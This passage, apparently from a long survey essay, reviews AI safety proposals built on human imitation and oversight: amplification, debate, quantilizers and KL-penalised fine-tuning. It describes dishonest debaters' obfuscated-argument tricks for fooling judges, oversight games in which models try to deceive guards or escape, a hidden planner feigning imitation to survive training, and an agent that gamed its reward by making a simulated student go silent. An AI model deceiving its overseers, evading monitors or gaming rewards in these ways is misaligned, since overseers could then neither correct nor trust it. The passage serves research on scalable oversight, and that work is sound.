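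A copy can also start the selection on purpose, by asking a thousand others for the best argument about the flood wall and keeping the one he finds most convincing. That argument may only be the one that best exploits his weaknesses. Yudkowsky feared that a large tree might run a powerful search for whatever its members approve of. He expected such a search to manipulate them, since human minds are not secure systems. Christiano agreed that this would leave designers with the problem they started with. He hoped that copies could become more capable together without such a search.

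Copies could protect themselves by being more careful about what they read. Ought describes meta-execution, which hides a risky message behind pointers and has several copies analyse it piece by piece, so that no copy has to read all of it. Another proposal has copies refuse questions about politics or decision theory. Dai objected that the tree could then not help with moral and social progress. Christiano wrote from the start that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect his interests.

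### A person with a rulebook

William Saunders, who worked on Ought's experiments, thought people were too easily reassured by the idea of a kind person at every point in the tree. If each copy is like a worker hired online, who reads a question and does his best, the copies' good intentions don't show that the whole system will be safe. They might hand control to a dangerous process without noticing.

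Saunders preferred to think of a team of safety researchers who write down 100 million questions in advance. For each one, they would list the subquestions to ask and supply a simple program to combine the answers. They could then test the resulting table and perhaps prove things about it. A table that could handle everything would be too large to write, so the team would instead write a manual and train a person, Bob, to follow it. Bob would apply the manual to questions the team could not list, as a translator can handle sentences that aren't in any phrasebook.

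The questions would have to be very short for the team to study what Bob might do with them. Even six letters allow about 309 million possible strings, three times as many as the entries in the table. Short messages leave less room for a manipulative argument, but Bob could still receive a whole one in fragments if a message led him to ask a question, the answer prompted another question, and so on. Short messages also make it harder for Bob to notice that something is wrong.

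Dai thought this gave up much of HCH's appeal. Its supporters had hoped that human judgment would cope with problems the designers never thought of, but a rulebook again relies on researchers to find every important problem beforehand. Saunders partly agreed. He pointed out that Bob, unlike a table, could still understand a question with a typing error, and that researchers could add a thousand extra questions to check for signs of trouble. But they would still need to be confident that these checks could correct the reasoning however it went wrong.

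## Training machines to stand in for the consulted humans

HCH needs copies of Hugh that answer instantly, and nobody can make them. Christiano's practical version, iterated amplification (also called iterated distillation and amplification), replaces the copies with a machine-learning model and improves it in rounds. Distillation means training a fast model to reproduce the output of a slower process, which here is Hugh working with his assistants.

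### The loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training procedure. If X is the current model, each round goes like this:

1. Hugh takes a question and breaks it into subquestions.
2. Copies of X answer the subquestions.
3. Hugh combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. After many such questions, developers train X to give Hugh's final answers directly, without his help.
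5. Hugh starts again with the improved X, and the two can now handle harder questions.

X begins by answering at random, so at first it can learn to answer only the questions Hugh can answer alone. In the flood wall example, it would learn to count the floods in a short stretch of records. Hugh would then ask it for three such counts and add them up, and X would learn to give the total for ninety years in one step. After five successful rounds, X could say whether to build the wall, a question that took 121 people in the tree to answer.

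In symbols, Xₙ₊₁(q) ≈ H(q, Xₙ). This is the definition of a tree of limited depth, except that each new model only approximates the answers Hugh would give with the previous model's help. To save Hugh's time, Christiano and colleagues also train another model to predict how he splits questions and combines answers, and use it to produce most of the training data.

For each round to preserve Hugh's judgment, Hugh and his assistants must give better answers than one assistant would, by Hugh's own standards, and training must pass those standards on to the new X. The training questions must also cover the subquestions that come up.

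Christiano and colleagues point out that teamwork can be inefficient and still give X something to learn, as when ten copies together do only 10% better than one. But training loses some ability. Suppose a single number can measure performance, and the new X recovers 95% of the team's performance. Each round then multiplies performance by 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, so it doubles in about 16 rounds. If X recovers only 90%, the factor is 0.99 and X gets slightly worse each round.

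Training can also add something that didn't come from Hugh, because developers don't choose how X arrives at its answers. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, since X may find a quicker way to solve a problem than dividing it up. But X might learn to predict what Hugh's team would say instead of working out what is true, and both methods give the same answers wherever the team is right. Hugh builds on X's answers in the next round, so later models can learn a fault introduced in training.

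*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which Hugh and his assistants also examine the model whenever its training target changes. This could catch some faults, but the assistants are copies of the model and may share its blind spots.

### What the early experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five kinds of puzzle with exact answers, using a hand-written program in place of Hugh. In one puzzle, X received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to predict an item's position after up to 63 shuffles. To find where item 7 goes in 20 shuffles, the program first queried X for the item's position after ten, then for where the item in that position goes in ten more. The program could look up the result of a single shuffle, but X had to learn the rest from answers it had helped to produce.

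X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. Amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program that played Hugh, depending on the puzzle, while the model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. If a person replaced the program and took 15 minutes per call, 24,000 calls would take 6,000 hours, or about three working years.

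The experiment showed that the loop can be stable without anyone supplying the right answers to whole questions. It did not test whether people can divide real problems, or whether a model can learn the untidy ways they would do it. The puzzles also involved no value judgments, and Christiano and colleagues knew in advance that the program's method of dividing them worked.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used real people and a harder task. They trained versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to summarise novels that averaged over 100,000 words. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. People trained it by writing sample summaries and by choosing the better of two summaries from the model. They saw only the text being summarised, which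 after the first round was itself a set of summaries. Wu and colleagues estimated that each piece of training data would have cost over 50 times as much if people had needed to read the whole book.

Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the machine-written ones. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and more than 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

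Summaries of whole books also scored well below the individual steps, because mistakes lower in the tree carried over into the summaries above them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. More training on the upper levels didn't solve the problem. A model trained only on the first branch of the tree did about as well as one trained on all of it.

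Wu and colleagues' work on summarizing books is good evidence that models can help people supervise work they have no time to check themselves. But a fixed rule divided the books, so nobody had to work out how to split the task. The researchers also did not train a model to summarize a whole book directly, so they left out the last part of distillation, where there is no longer a tree of intermediate summaries for tracing a claim back to its passage.

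### How exact the imitation must be

In a 2018 critique, Yudkowsky objected to both parts of the loop, the team and the training of a machine to imitate it. His objection to the team was that people who don't understand a plan cannot keep it safe, which also applies to HCH.

He thought imitation was attractive, and illustrated why with a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. If developers train an AI to write such a program, they can easily test whether the program solves the cubes. It is much harder to confirm that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a well-meaning programmer would not add anything like this, because the programmer wouldn't.

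Any real imitation will be inexact, and Yudkowsky argued that its safety depends on how it differs from the original. He thought a copy that was just like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent would probably be safe, but that a copy that merely convinced people it was Christiano could have any harmful property that people can't detect. In iterated amplification, developers would combine these inexact copies into teams and train new models to imitate the teams, again inexactly. Yudkowsky wanted a reason to believe that the original person's goodness would survive both steps.

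He also argued that it is harder to imitate someone exactly than to outperform them. Building a Go program that beats a historical master is easier than building one whose games scholars can't tell from his. People are far more intelligent than pocket calculators but need pencil and paper to imitate one. A machine that could reproduce a day of human thought exactly would therefore probably be more capable than any human. Its developers would have to trust it before they could use the method, which was supposed to give them a machine they could trust.

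He and Christiano had earlier discussed training a million different imitators in the hope that at least one would be honest. Developers would compare their predictions, ask a real person wherever they disagreed, and discard the imitators that were wrong. Yudkowsky objected that this would take about a million times as much computation. Christiano agreed that this was impractical, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly rule a method out. He had at first hoped to find versions that needed less computation, but had become pessimistic about them.

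Christiano also accepted that perfect imitation was unrealistic, and said that his approach didn't depend on it. He wanted Hugh and his assistants, who together should be more capable than the model in training, to examine its reasoning as well as its output, so that they could notice a hidden purpose. Other methods would look for situations in which the model might behave badly, or prove that it would not. A poor imitation might then make many mistakes without working towards anything harmful. As in his plan for Arthur, each model would be only a little more capable than the last.

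Christiano regarded both kinds of checking as hard problems, and said that if either proved impossible he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. Yudkowsky seems right that an exact imitator would have to be very powerful. Language models have since shown that a machine can roughly imitate a lot of human writing without being superintelligent, so developers could start the loop with existing models. But Yudkowsky trusted this kind of imitation least. The models' output is convincing while their internal workings are unknown, which makes Christiano's checks even more necessary.

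### Letting two machines argue

Another model of equal ability could help Hugh with this checking. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI agents to take turns making short statements about a question. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

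*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model writes a long, complicated change to a company's software, and another claims that one function in it returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second objects to a step that relies on a shared code library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the company uses, and Hugh can look that up without reading the program.

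Amplification and debate both reduce a large question to small ones. In amplification, Hugh combines answers from every branch of the tree, whereas a debate follows only the branch in dispute. A debate about the flood wall could be settled with five questions instead of 121. But training rewards whatever arguments win, so debate makes the agents honest only if winning is easier with the truth than with a lie.

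In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described tests of this with people, who argued for right and wrong answers to physics questions. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater might make a vague claim and later choose whichever meaning suited them. Under the new rules for AI debates, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved at the moment it made the claim. The copy would not know how the debate had gone since.

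They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal mistake that neither debater can find. Suppose the question is whether a number several hundred digits long has any factors. A quick test shows that it does, although nobody can find them. The dishonest debater picks a smaller number and claims there are no factors below it and none above it. One claim must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If the debaters split the ranges further, almost every range Hugh looks at will contain no factors, just as the dishonest debater said.

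Hugh might learn to distrust this trick, but the physics arguments were harder to recognise. Barnes and Christiano describe how to build such an argument. The dishonest debater chooses a relevant claim that has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats this many times. After 20 such claims, about ten will be false, so the debater has plenty of false premises to argue from without needing to know which ones they are.

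Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano laid out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. At the bottom, the largest disagreement was over whether a step was almost certain or only 96% likely. Few people can reliably tell the two apart, but the difference decides the debate, because 30 independent steps that are each 96% likely have only a 29% chance of all being right.

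Amplification has the same weakness, since a tree of assistants can miss a single flaw hidden among many sound steps. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or strong enough to hold despite several mistakes. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

### Betting on where an argument fails

One solution is to require a debater to write out every step of its argument in a form that people can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning was short.

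Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the short debate but change the debaters' roles. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, not find her mistake. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. She gets a larger reward the further off Bob's estimate was, but only if she named the right direction. At the end, a human judges a claim small enough to check.

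Suppose Alice makes four subclaims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but neither knows which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.75 when it is false. Her average gain is

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

She does no better by saying it is too high. Bob can therefore reject the argument as a whole without finding the flaw, and Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaw from both of them.

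Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this against any dishonest Alice, using not much more computing power than she has. An honest Alice can win under two further conditions: she can answer every subquestion in her argument correctly, and the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance.

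For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. This has ρ = 4 however many studies there are, so if each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. But an argument that fails if any one of its 100 steps fails has ρ = 100, and the same 1% could add up to certain failure. Many proofs and engineering designs are like this, and the method's protection against false answers will tend to make it reject them even when they are correct.

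Bob's computation is another limit, because it grows with q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This expression equals 128 for two subclaims, about 164,000 for five and more than ten billion for ten, so Alice has to divide every question into very few parts. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. The proof still assumes that Hugh's final judgment is correct. It deals with flaws that nobody can find, but not with arguments that exploit his prejudices.

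### How large a gap an overseer can manage

Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky depended on keeping each overseer close in ability to the model it oversees. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much this helps. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. They rated each model's ability with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points higher has ten-to-one odds of winning.

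They then estimated the chance of success for a chain of guards. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, until the chain has covered a gap of 400 points. With the best number of steps, the chance was 51.7% for judging debates, 13.5% for finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting malicious code and 9.4% for stopping a role-played attempt by an AI to escape from a company. The chances were lower for larger gaps.

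Their formula shows that small steps aren't always better, because each step is safer but every step has to succeed. The table applies the formula to a gap of 400 points, assuming that both sides' skill at the game rises one point for each point of general ability.

| Steps in the chain | Success if the game is even between equals | Success if the guard has a 400-point advantage between equals |
|---|---|---|
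| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 37% |

Extra steps help only if the game already favours the overseer, and even then only up to a point. Developers would therefore gain more from making the overseer's job easier, for instance by letting it see how the model reasons, than from adding more steps. The percentages are rough because Engels and colleagues used simple games and no human overseers. More capable judges also did better in debates on one set of general-knowledge questions, perhaps partly because they already knew more of the answers.

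### Experiments with human and model judges

Early results with people were encouraging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone or people without its help.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, who answered questions about unfamiliar technologies. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer that could be right or wrong, made no clear difference. The improvement from debate is modest, since guessing between the two possible answers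 would have been right half the time.

Debate had mixed results with weaker AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let groups of AI judges discuss their answers. In groups with little variety, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Mixed groups showed the opposite pattern. The result for groups with little variety is a bad sign for plans that rely on many copies of one person or one model to correct each other.

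*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines why some AI judges benefit from criticism. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic assessed whether the solution was right, and a weaker model acted as judge. The critic improved the verdicts in three of five combinations of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. Criticism helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it. Further rounds of argument did not measurably improve the verdicts. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that a single good critique may be enough when the judge can check it.

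These experiments used debate to help judges but did not train the debaters. Carro and colleagues describe two recent attempts to train debaters. In one, Wells and colleagues improved a model's accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking than with ordinary AI feedback.

### What laboratories use

Developers already use models in place of some human judges. According to Elasky and colleagues, when no program can check the results, as in creative writing or experiment design, the later stages of training rely heavily on ratings from human experts, other models, or both. A model that rates answers does part of Hugh's job, but this is much less than the full loop, in which a person works with each new model on harder questions and the next model learns from their joint answers.

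Debate has been a research topic at Anthropic. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described a plan for AIs to debate each other with a human moderator. He hoped that a human would fully understand why an AI's answer was correct before people relied on it. Ratings by another model are much cheaper because nobody has to understand the answer.

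## Keeping an AI's behaviour close to what a human would do

Christiano's plan for training machines to imitate people depends on checking how a model reasons, and nobody can yet do that reliably. Developers could instead restrict what the model does. They would start from a probability distribution over the actions a human might take and limit how far the AI may depart from it. A system is called imitation-bounded if its behaviour stays close to a human demonstrator's by construction.

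The strictest version is a "copycat", which predicts what its user would do and does that. In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, Christiano says its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. But a perfect copycat is no better at its job than the person it copies, so most designs in this family allow some departure from what the person would do.

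### Choosing among the better human actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market. An ordinary maximizer picks the action it expects to earn the most, even if that action crashes the market, because its goal doesn't include avoiding crashes. A quantilizer ranks the actions a human might take by how well they serve the goal, then picks at random from the top fraction q, with each action weighted by how likely a human is to take it. If q is 1, the AI imitates humans, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that can choose only among actions a human might take.

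*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of why picking at random can help. A model can give three answers, and developers choose between them with a score that partly rewards something irrelevant.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Flawed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

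A maximizer always gives C, the worst answer. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws from the top 10%, of which 2% is C and 8% is A. It therefore gives C a fifth of the time and A otherwise, for an average quality of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for plain imitation. With q = 0.5 the average rises to 0.88, but with q = 0.02 the quantilizer always gives C, like the maximizer.

### The bound and what it allows

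Taylor's guarantee follows from how rarely a quantilizer can choose any one action. If a human takes action *a* with probability p(*a*), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most p(*a*)/q, because it spreads its choices over a fraction q of the human's. Let c(*a*) be the harm an action does that the goal leaves out, which is never negative. Then

expected harm ≤ Σ (p(*a*)/q) × c(*a*) = (1/q) × the human's expected harm

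This protection applies even to disasters the designers never thought of, as long as the human would almost never cause them. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same protection serves the goal better.

Suppose each of a human's decisions has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most 100 times as high, or one in 10,000. Over 10,000 decisions, the expected number of disasters is at most one, compared with 0.01 for the human. The quantilizer reaches this limit only if its goal ranks every disastrous action in the top 1%. In that case, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63% if the decisions are independent.

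The table compares this risk with what the AI gains, assuming that the results of human actions follow a bell curve and that the AI ranks them correctly.

| q | Average result, in standard deviations above the human average | Highest chance of disaster per decision | Highest expected disasters in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
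| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

Every tenfold cut in q multiplies the possible harm by ten, while the improvement in results gets smaller each time.

### Where the guarantee weakens

Adding up the risk in this way assumes that each disaster comes from a single decision. MIRI notes that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a disaster requires three particular moves, each harmless alone. With q = 0.01, the AI can make each move 100 times as likely, so the combination can become a million times as likely. Designers could keep the factor at 100 by applying the rule to whole plans instead. But the AI would then need a good model of the long plans people make, and it could make useful plans at most 100 times as likely too.

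Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) examined what the guarantee assumes about effects that the goal leaves out. The guarantee works best if these effects are only harmful and the human rarely causes them. That is plausible for simple tasks, since a teacher who forgets to mention a mistake probably doesn't make it often. But if ordinary actions can have enormous unseen benefits as well as harms, these may roughly cancel out for the human, and a quantilizer could keep the harms and lose the benefits. In that case, only plain imitation is sure to do no worse than the human on average. Carey thought the second case applied to a fully general, autonomous AI.

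Taylor's design also requires someone to supply the human distribution. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The nearest common technique is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and developers keep the one with the highest score. Best-of-n sampling makes any answer at most n times as likely as it would be in a single sample, a bound similar to the quantilizer's.

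Such limits can do little when the starting distribution already contains bad answers that score well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect of optimisation on a small set of invented outputs, whose average true reward is 0.3085 at the start. With one flawed score, unrestricted optimisation raises the true reward to about 0.67, but further optimisation lowers it to 0.40. A method restricted to limited changes ends at 0.60. With another flawed score, the restricted method reaches a score of 0.87 while the true reward falls to 0.04, because the harmful output was easy to reach from the starting distribution. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to reduce this problem in best-of-n sampling through pessimism, and analyses a case where the score is wrong only about unfamiliar answers.

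### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

A learned model of a person will sometimes be wrong about them, and an AI that acts on the error may end up in situations that the person would never have got into. Researchers can restart a simulation when this happens, but an AI working as a sales representative can't restart a relationship with a client. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator designed for settings that never reset.

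Their imitator keeps many models of the person, with a probability for each, and uses only those whose probability is not too far below that of the most probable ones. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. Suppose three models give Hugh a 70%, 60% and 20% chance of approving a loan, and so a 30%, 40% and 80% chance of refusing it. The imitator approves the loan with probability 20% and refuses it with probability 30%. With the remaining 50% probability, it asks Hugh to decide and learns from his answer. When the models agree, the probabilities of the actions add up to 100%, so it doesn't ask.

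The first theorem limits how often the imitator asks. If θₜ is its probability of asking at step t, then over an unlimited future

expected sum of θₜ³ ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

Here |A| is the number of possible actions, w is the probability the imitator initially gives the correct model of Hugh, and α sets how improbable a model can become, relative to the most probable ones, before the imitator ignores it. The imitator may keep asking forever, but less and less often. For example, asking with probability 1/√t at decision t would satisfy a bound of this kind and would mean about 2,000 questions in the first million decisions.

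Another theorem shows that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator always takes the correct model seriously. As long as it does, it never gives an action a higher probability than Hugh would, so it never does anything he would never do. The main result covers events that are merely unlikely under Hugh, but its limit on their probability is much weaker and falls slowly as the events become rarer.

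They tested the imitator on an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients, each of whom quits if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered 531,441 models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, equal to about 4% of the recommendations it had to make, and no client quit.

This is much better than the guaranteed limit on asking. If all the models start out equally likely, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be useful for a run of this length. The simulation is better evidence of how the method might behave, but in it the real agent was certain to match one of the models. The proofs assume the same of real people, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. Designers must also choose α without knowing w, and the strongest theorems require the world to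 react in the same way whether the human or the imitator acted. That assumption would fail if, for example, a client disliked dealing with machines and reacted differently to them.

### Why a penalty for departing can fail

Developers of language models commonly use a less strict method. They train a model to predict human text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that this penalty can stop working as models become more capable, because it keeps the model close to a prediction of human behaviour rather than to human behaviour itself.

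The usual measure of departure is KL divergence. If the agent takes action *a* with probability π(*a*) and the base model would take it with probability β(*a*), the divergence is

Σ π(*a*) × ln(π(*a*)/β(*a*))

Making a behaviour certain therefore requires a divergence from the base model of ln(1/β), measured in nats. If the base model gives the behaviour a one-in-a-million chance, the divergence is about 14 nats. If the chance is zero, the divergence is infinite, so no finite limit allows the behaviour.

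Suppose Hugh would never disable his employer's alarm, but a model trained to imitate him gives this a 0.1% chance because its training data never shows him near the alarm. Penalising an agent for departing from Hugh would rule the action out. If the agent is instead penalised for departing from the model, it can disable the alarm 0.1% of the time with no penalty, or every time with a penalty of about 7 nats. The agent can therefore be infinitely far from Hugh even if it is close to the model and the model is close to Hugh.

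Better training would not necessarily remove the loophole. For any model of Hugh, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, such as his first email to the White House, and then pursues the agent's reward by any means. Both models fit Hugh's past behaviour equally well, so a careful imitator has to assign some probability to the second. If the second model's program is only 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the first model's probability. An agent that switches to the strange behaviour therefore incurs a single penalty of roughly 14 nats, however long the behaviour continues.

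More data rules out particular versions of this behaviour, but new kinds of event keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after developers have collected enormous datasets. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly, so the budget that developers can safely allow hardly grows with more training.

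Their proof uses an ideal reasoner that no computer could run, so they also looked for the same weakness in a real model. An agent based on the language model Mixtral played a teacher, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and a conversation had room for many more empty replies than full ones. The agent learned to say nothing so that the student would also say nothing.

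With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent used much of it to fall silent, after which staying silent used almost none. With 10 nats it did this less consistently. A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that would otherwise happen in about one in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubted that real teachers respond with repeated silence even that often. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Lengthening the conversation under the same total budget did not make the silence less frequent, even though the average departure per word fell, so developers who watch only the average could miss the problem.

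The experiment used one artificial task and a handful of training runs, and the behaviour it produced, a teacher staying silent, was far from catastrophic. It also did not test the claim that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple. But it shows that a fairly tight budget can allow behaviour very unlike a person's.

Cohen and colleagues propose penalising departures from the cautious imitator instead. Since the imitator never gives an action more probability than Hugh would, any agent is at least as close to Hugh as it is to the imitator. They describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent must sometimes stop and ask, and nobody knows how to build a practical version for a language model. Training several models and looking for disagreement might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on that where mistakes could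 be catastrophic, because all the models might fail to account for the same possibility.

### Objections to copying people at all

These designs assume that a machine can do roughly what a person does. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano objects that machines and people have different abilities. He imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, and a robot that needs ten seconds to stack them. The robot can also knock the blocks over exactly as the person does when he fails.

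By most measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. He fails 5% of the time, so its KL divergence from him is then ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. Stacking slowly has an infinite divergence because he never does it, even though it is what he wants. The cautious imitator would not solve this, since it too gives no probability to things the person never does. Christiano concluded that developers can't guarantee a machine will never do what the user wouldn't do, and that such a guarantee isn't quite what anyone wants. He thought they would have to train the machine to maximise something, perhaps a person's rating of how well it achieved the intended result. This brings back the difficulties of acting on approval.

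David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, suggested that because people plan, a model that predicts their decisions well will probably learn to plan too, though not exactly as they do. People may look only a few years ahead, or stop once a result is good enough. A model might learn to plan without these limits, because planning without limits is simpler to describe, and could then pursue its aims in dangerous ways. Krueger was quite uncertain about this. He noted that small mistakes in imitation may be harmless, and that developers could choose models that are less able to plan.

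Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to Krueger and to five similar arguments. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that few would let humanity die out if they did. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would be a terrible imitation, and a capable learner should notice the difference between human planning and planning without limits. The limits appear throughout its training data, since even very careful people don't take over the world to make sure a project succeeds. A model that followed human habits in most situations but planned without limits in a few would be more complicated than one that always followed them.

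Cohen and Hutter also consider the possibility that a hidden planner imitates people during training to survive until it can act freely. They argue that during training such a planner would only approve the output of the part that does the imitating, which wouldn't improve the predictions, so training would tend to replace it with something that does.

The case for keeping an AI's behaviour close to a human's is strong for situations like those in the data. It is weaker for an AI that acquires great power, because if nobody has ever had total control, the data has no examples of what a person would do with it. An accurate imitator might then behave as badly as some people would, which is the old worry that power corrupts.

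Cohen helped write both this defence of imitation and the warning about penalties, and the two are compatible. If an imitator gives some disastrous behaviour a tiny probability, sampling from it will rarely produce that behaviour. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns reward, so it can make the same behaviour almost certain.

### What the bound costs a developer

Strictly limiting how far an AI can depart from human behaviour keeps it near the human level, but loosening the limit leaves little protection. Carey wrote that imitation can produce minds that are faster than people but not better at thinking. Cohen and colleagues expect their method to allow "decently-superhuman performance" at most. Imitating a person who has AI assistants, as in iterated amplification, would give the AI a more capable example to copy. But if developers run a quantilizer, train a new imitator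 on its output and repeat, the possible increases in the risk of disaster multiply. Three rounds with q = 0.1 can make a disaster 1,000 times as likely as it was with the original person, the same factor as one round with q = 0.001.

Asking for help also costs money. If an AI makes a million decisions a day and asks about 0.1% of them, a person taking a minute per question would need almost seventeen hours to answer all 1,000. A rival whose AI never asks avoids this expense and doesn't have to wait for answers.

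Competition therefore pushes developers to loosen the limit, much as Vinge expected it to favour machines without strict rules. A smaller q improves results at once, but the harm may take a long time to appear. Suppose a company cuts q from 0.1 to 0.01, raising its maximum chance of disaster per decision from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. Even at that maximum, it has about a 90% chance of making its next thousand decisions without a disaster, and may then conclude that the old limit was needlessly strict. Its competitors then have a reason to follow. The company also keeps the extra profit, while a serious disaster would mostly harm other people.

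Quantilizers may still suit tasks for which being somewhat better than a skilled person is enough. Taylor suggested using them to limit an AI's impact only in a chosen domain. Carey thought it would be valuable if even a few important tasks qualified, but said this needed experiments. For other tasks, governments could require all developers to respect the same limit, so that nobody gains by dropping it. Inspectors would have to check both the size of the limit and what it is measured from. The silent teacher, for example, stayed within its budget throughout because the budget measured its distance from a language model, not from a real teacher.

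## Language models as minds derived from human writing

Developers who limit how far an AI may depart from human behaviour usually measure that distance from a language model, because they have no better stand-in for people. Language models are the first human-derived minds to work on a large scale, and they have revived the hope that such minds will be safe, although nobody built them to carry out Vinge's or Christiano's plans.

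### How predicting text produces a character

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, a neural network learns to predict large amounts of mostly human text. Given part of a document, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it assigns probability p to the actual next word, its loss is −ln p, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

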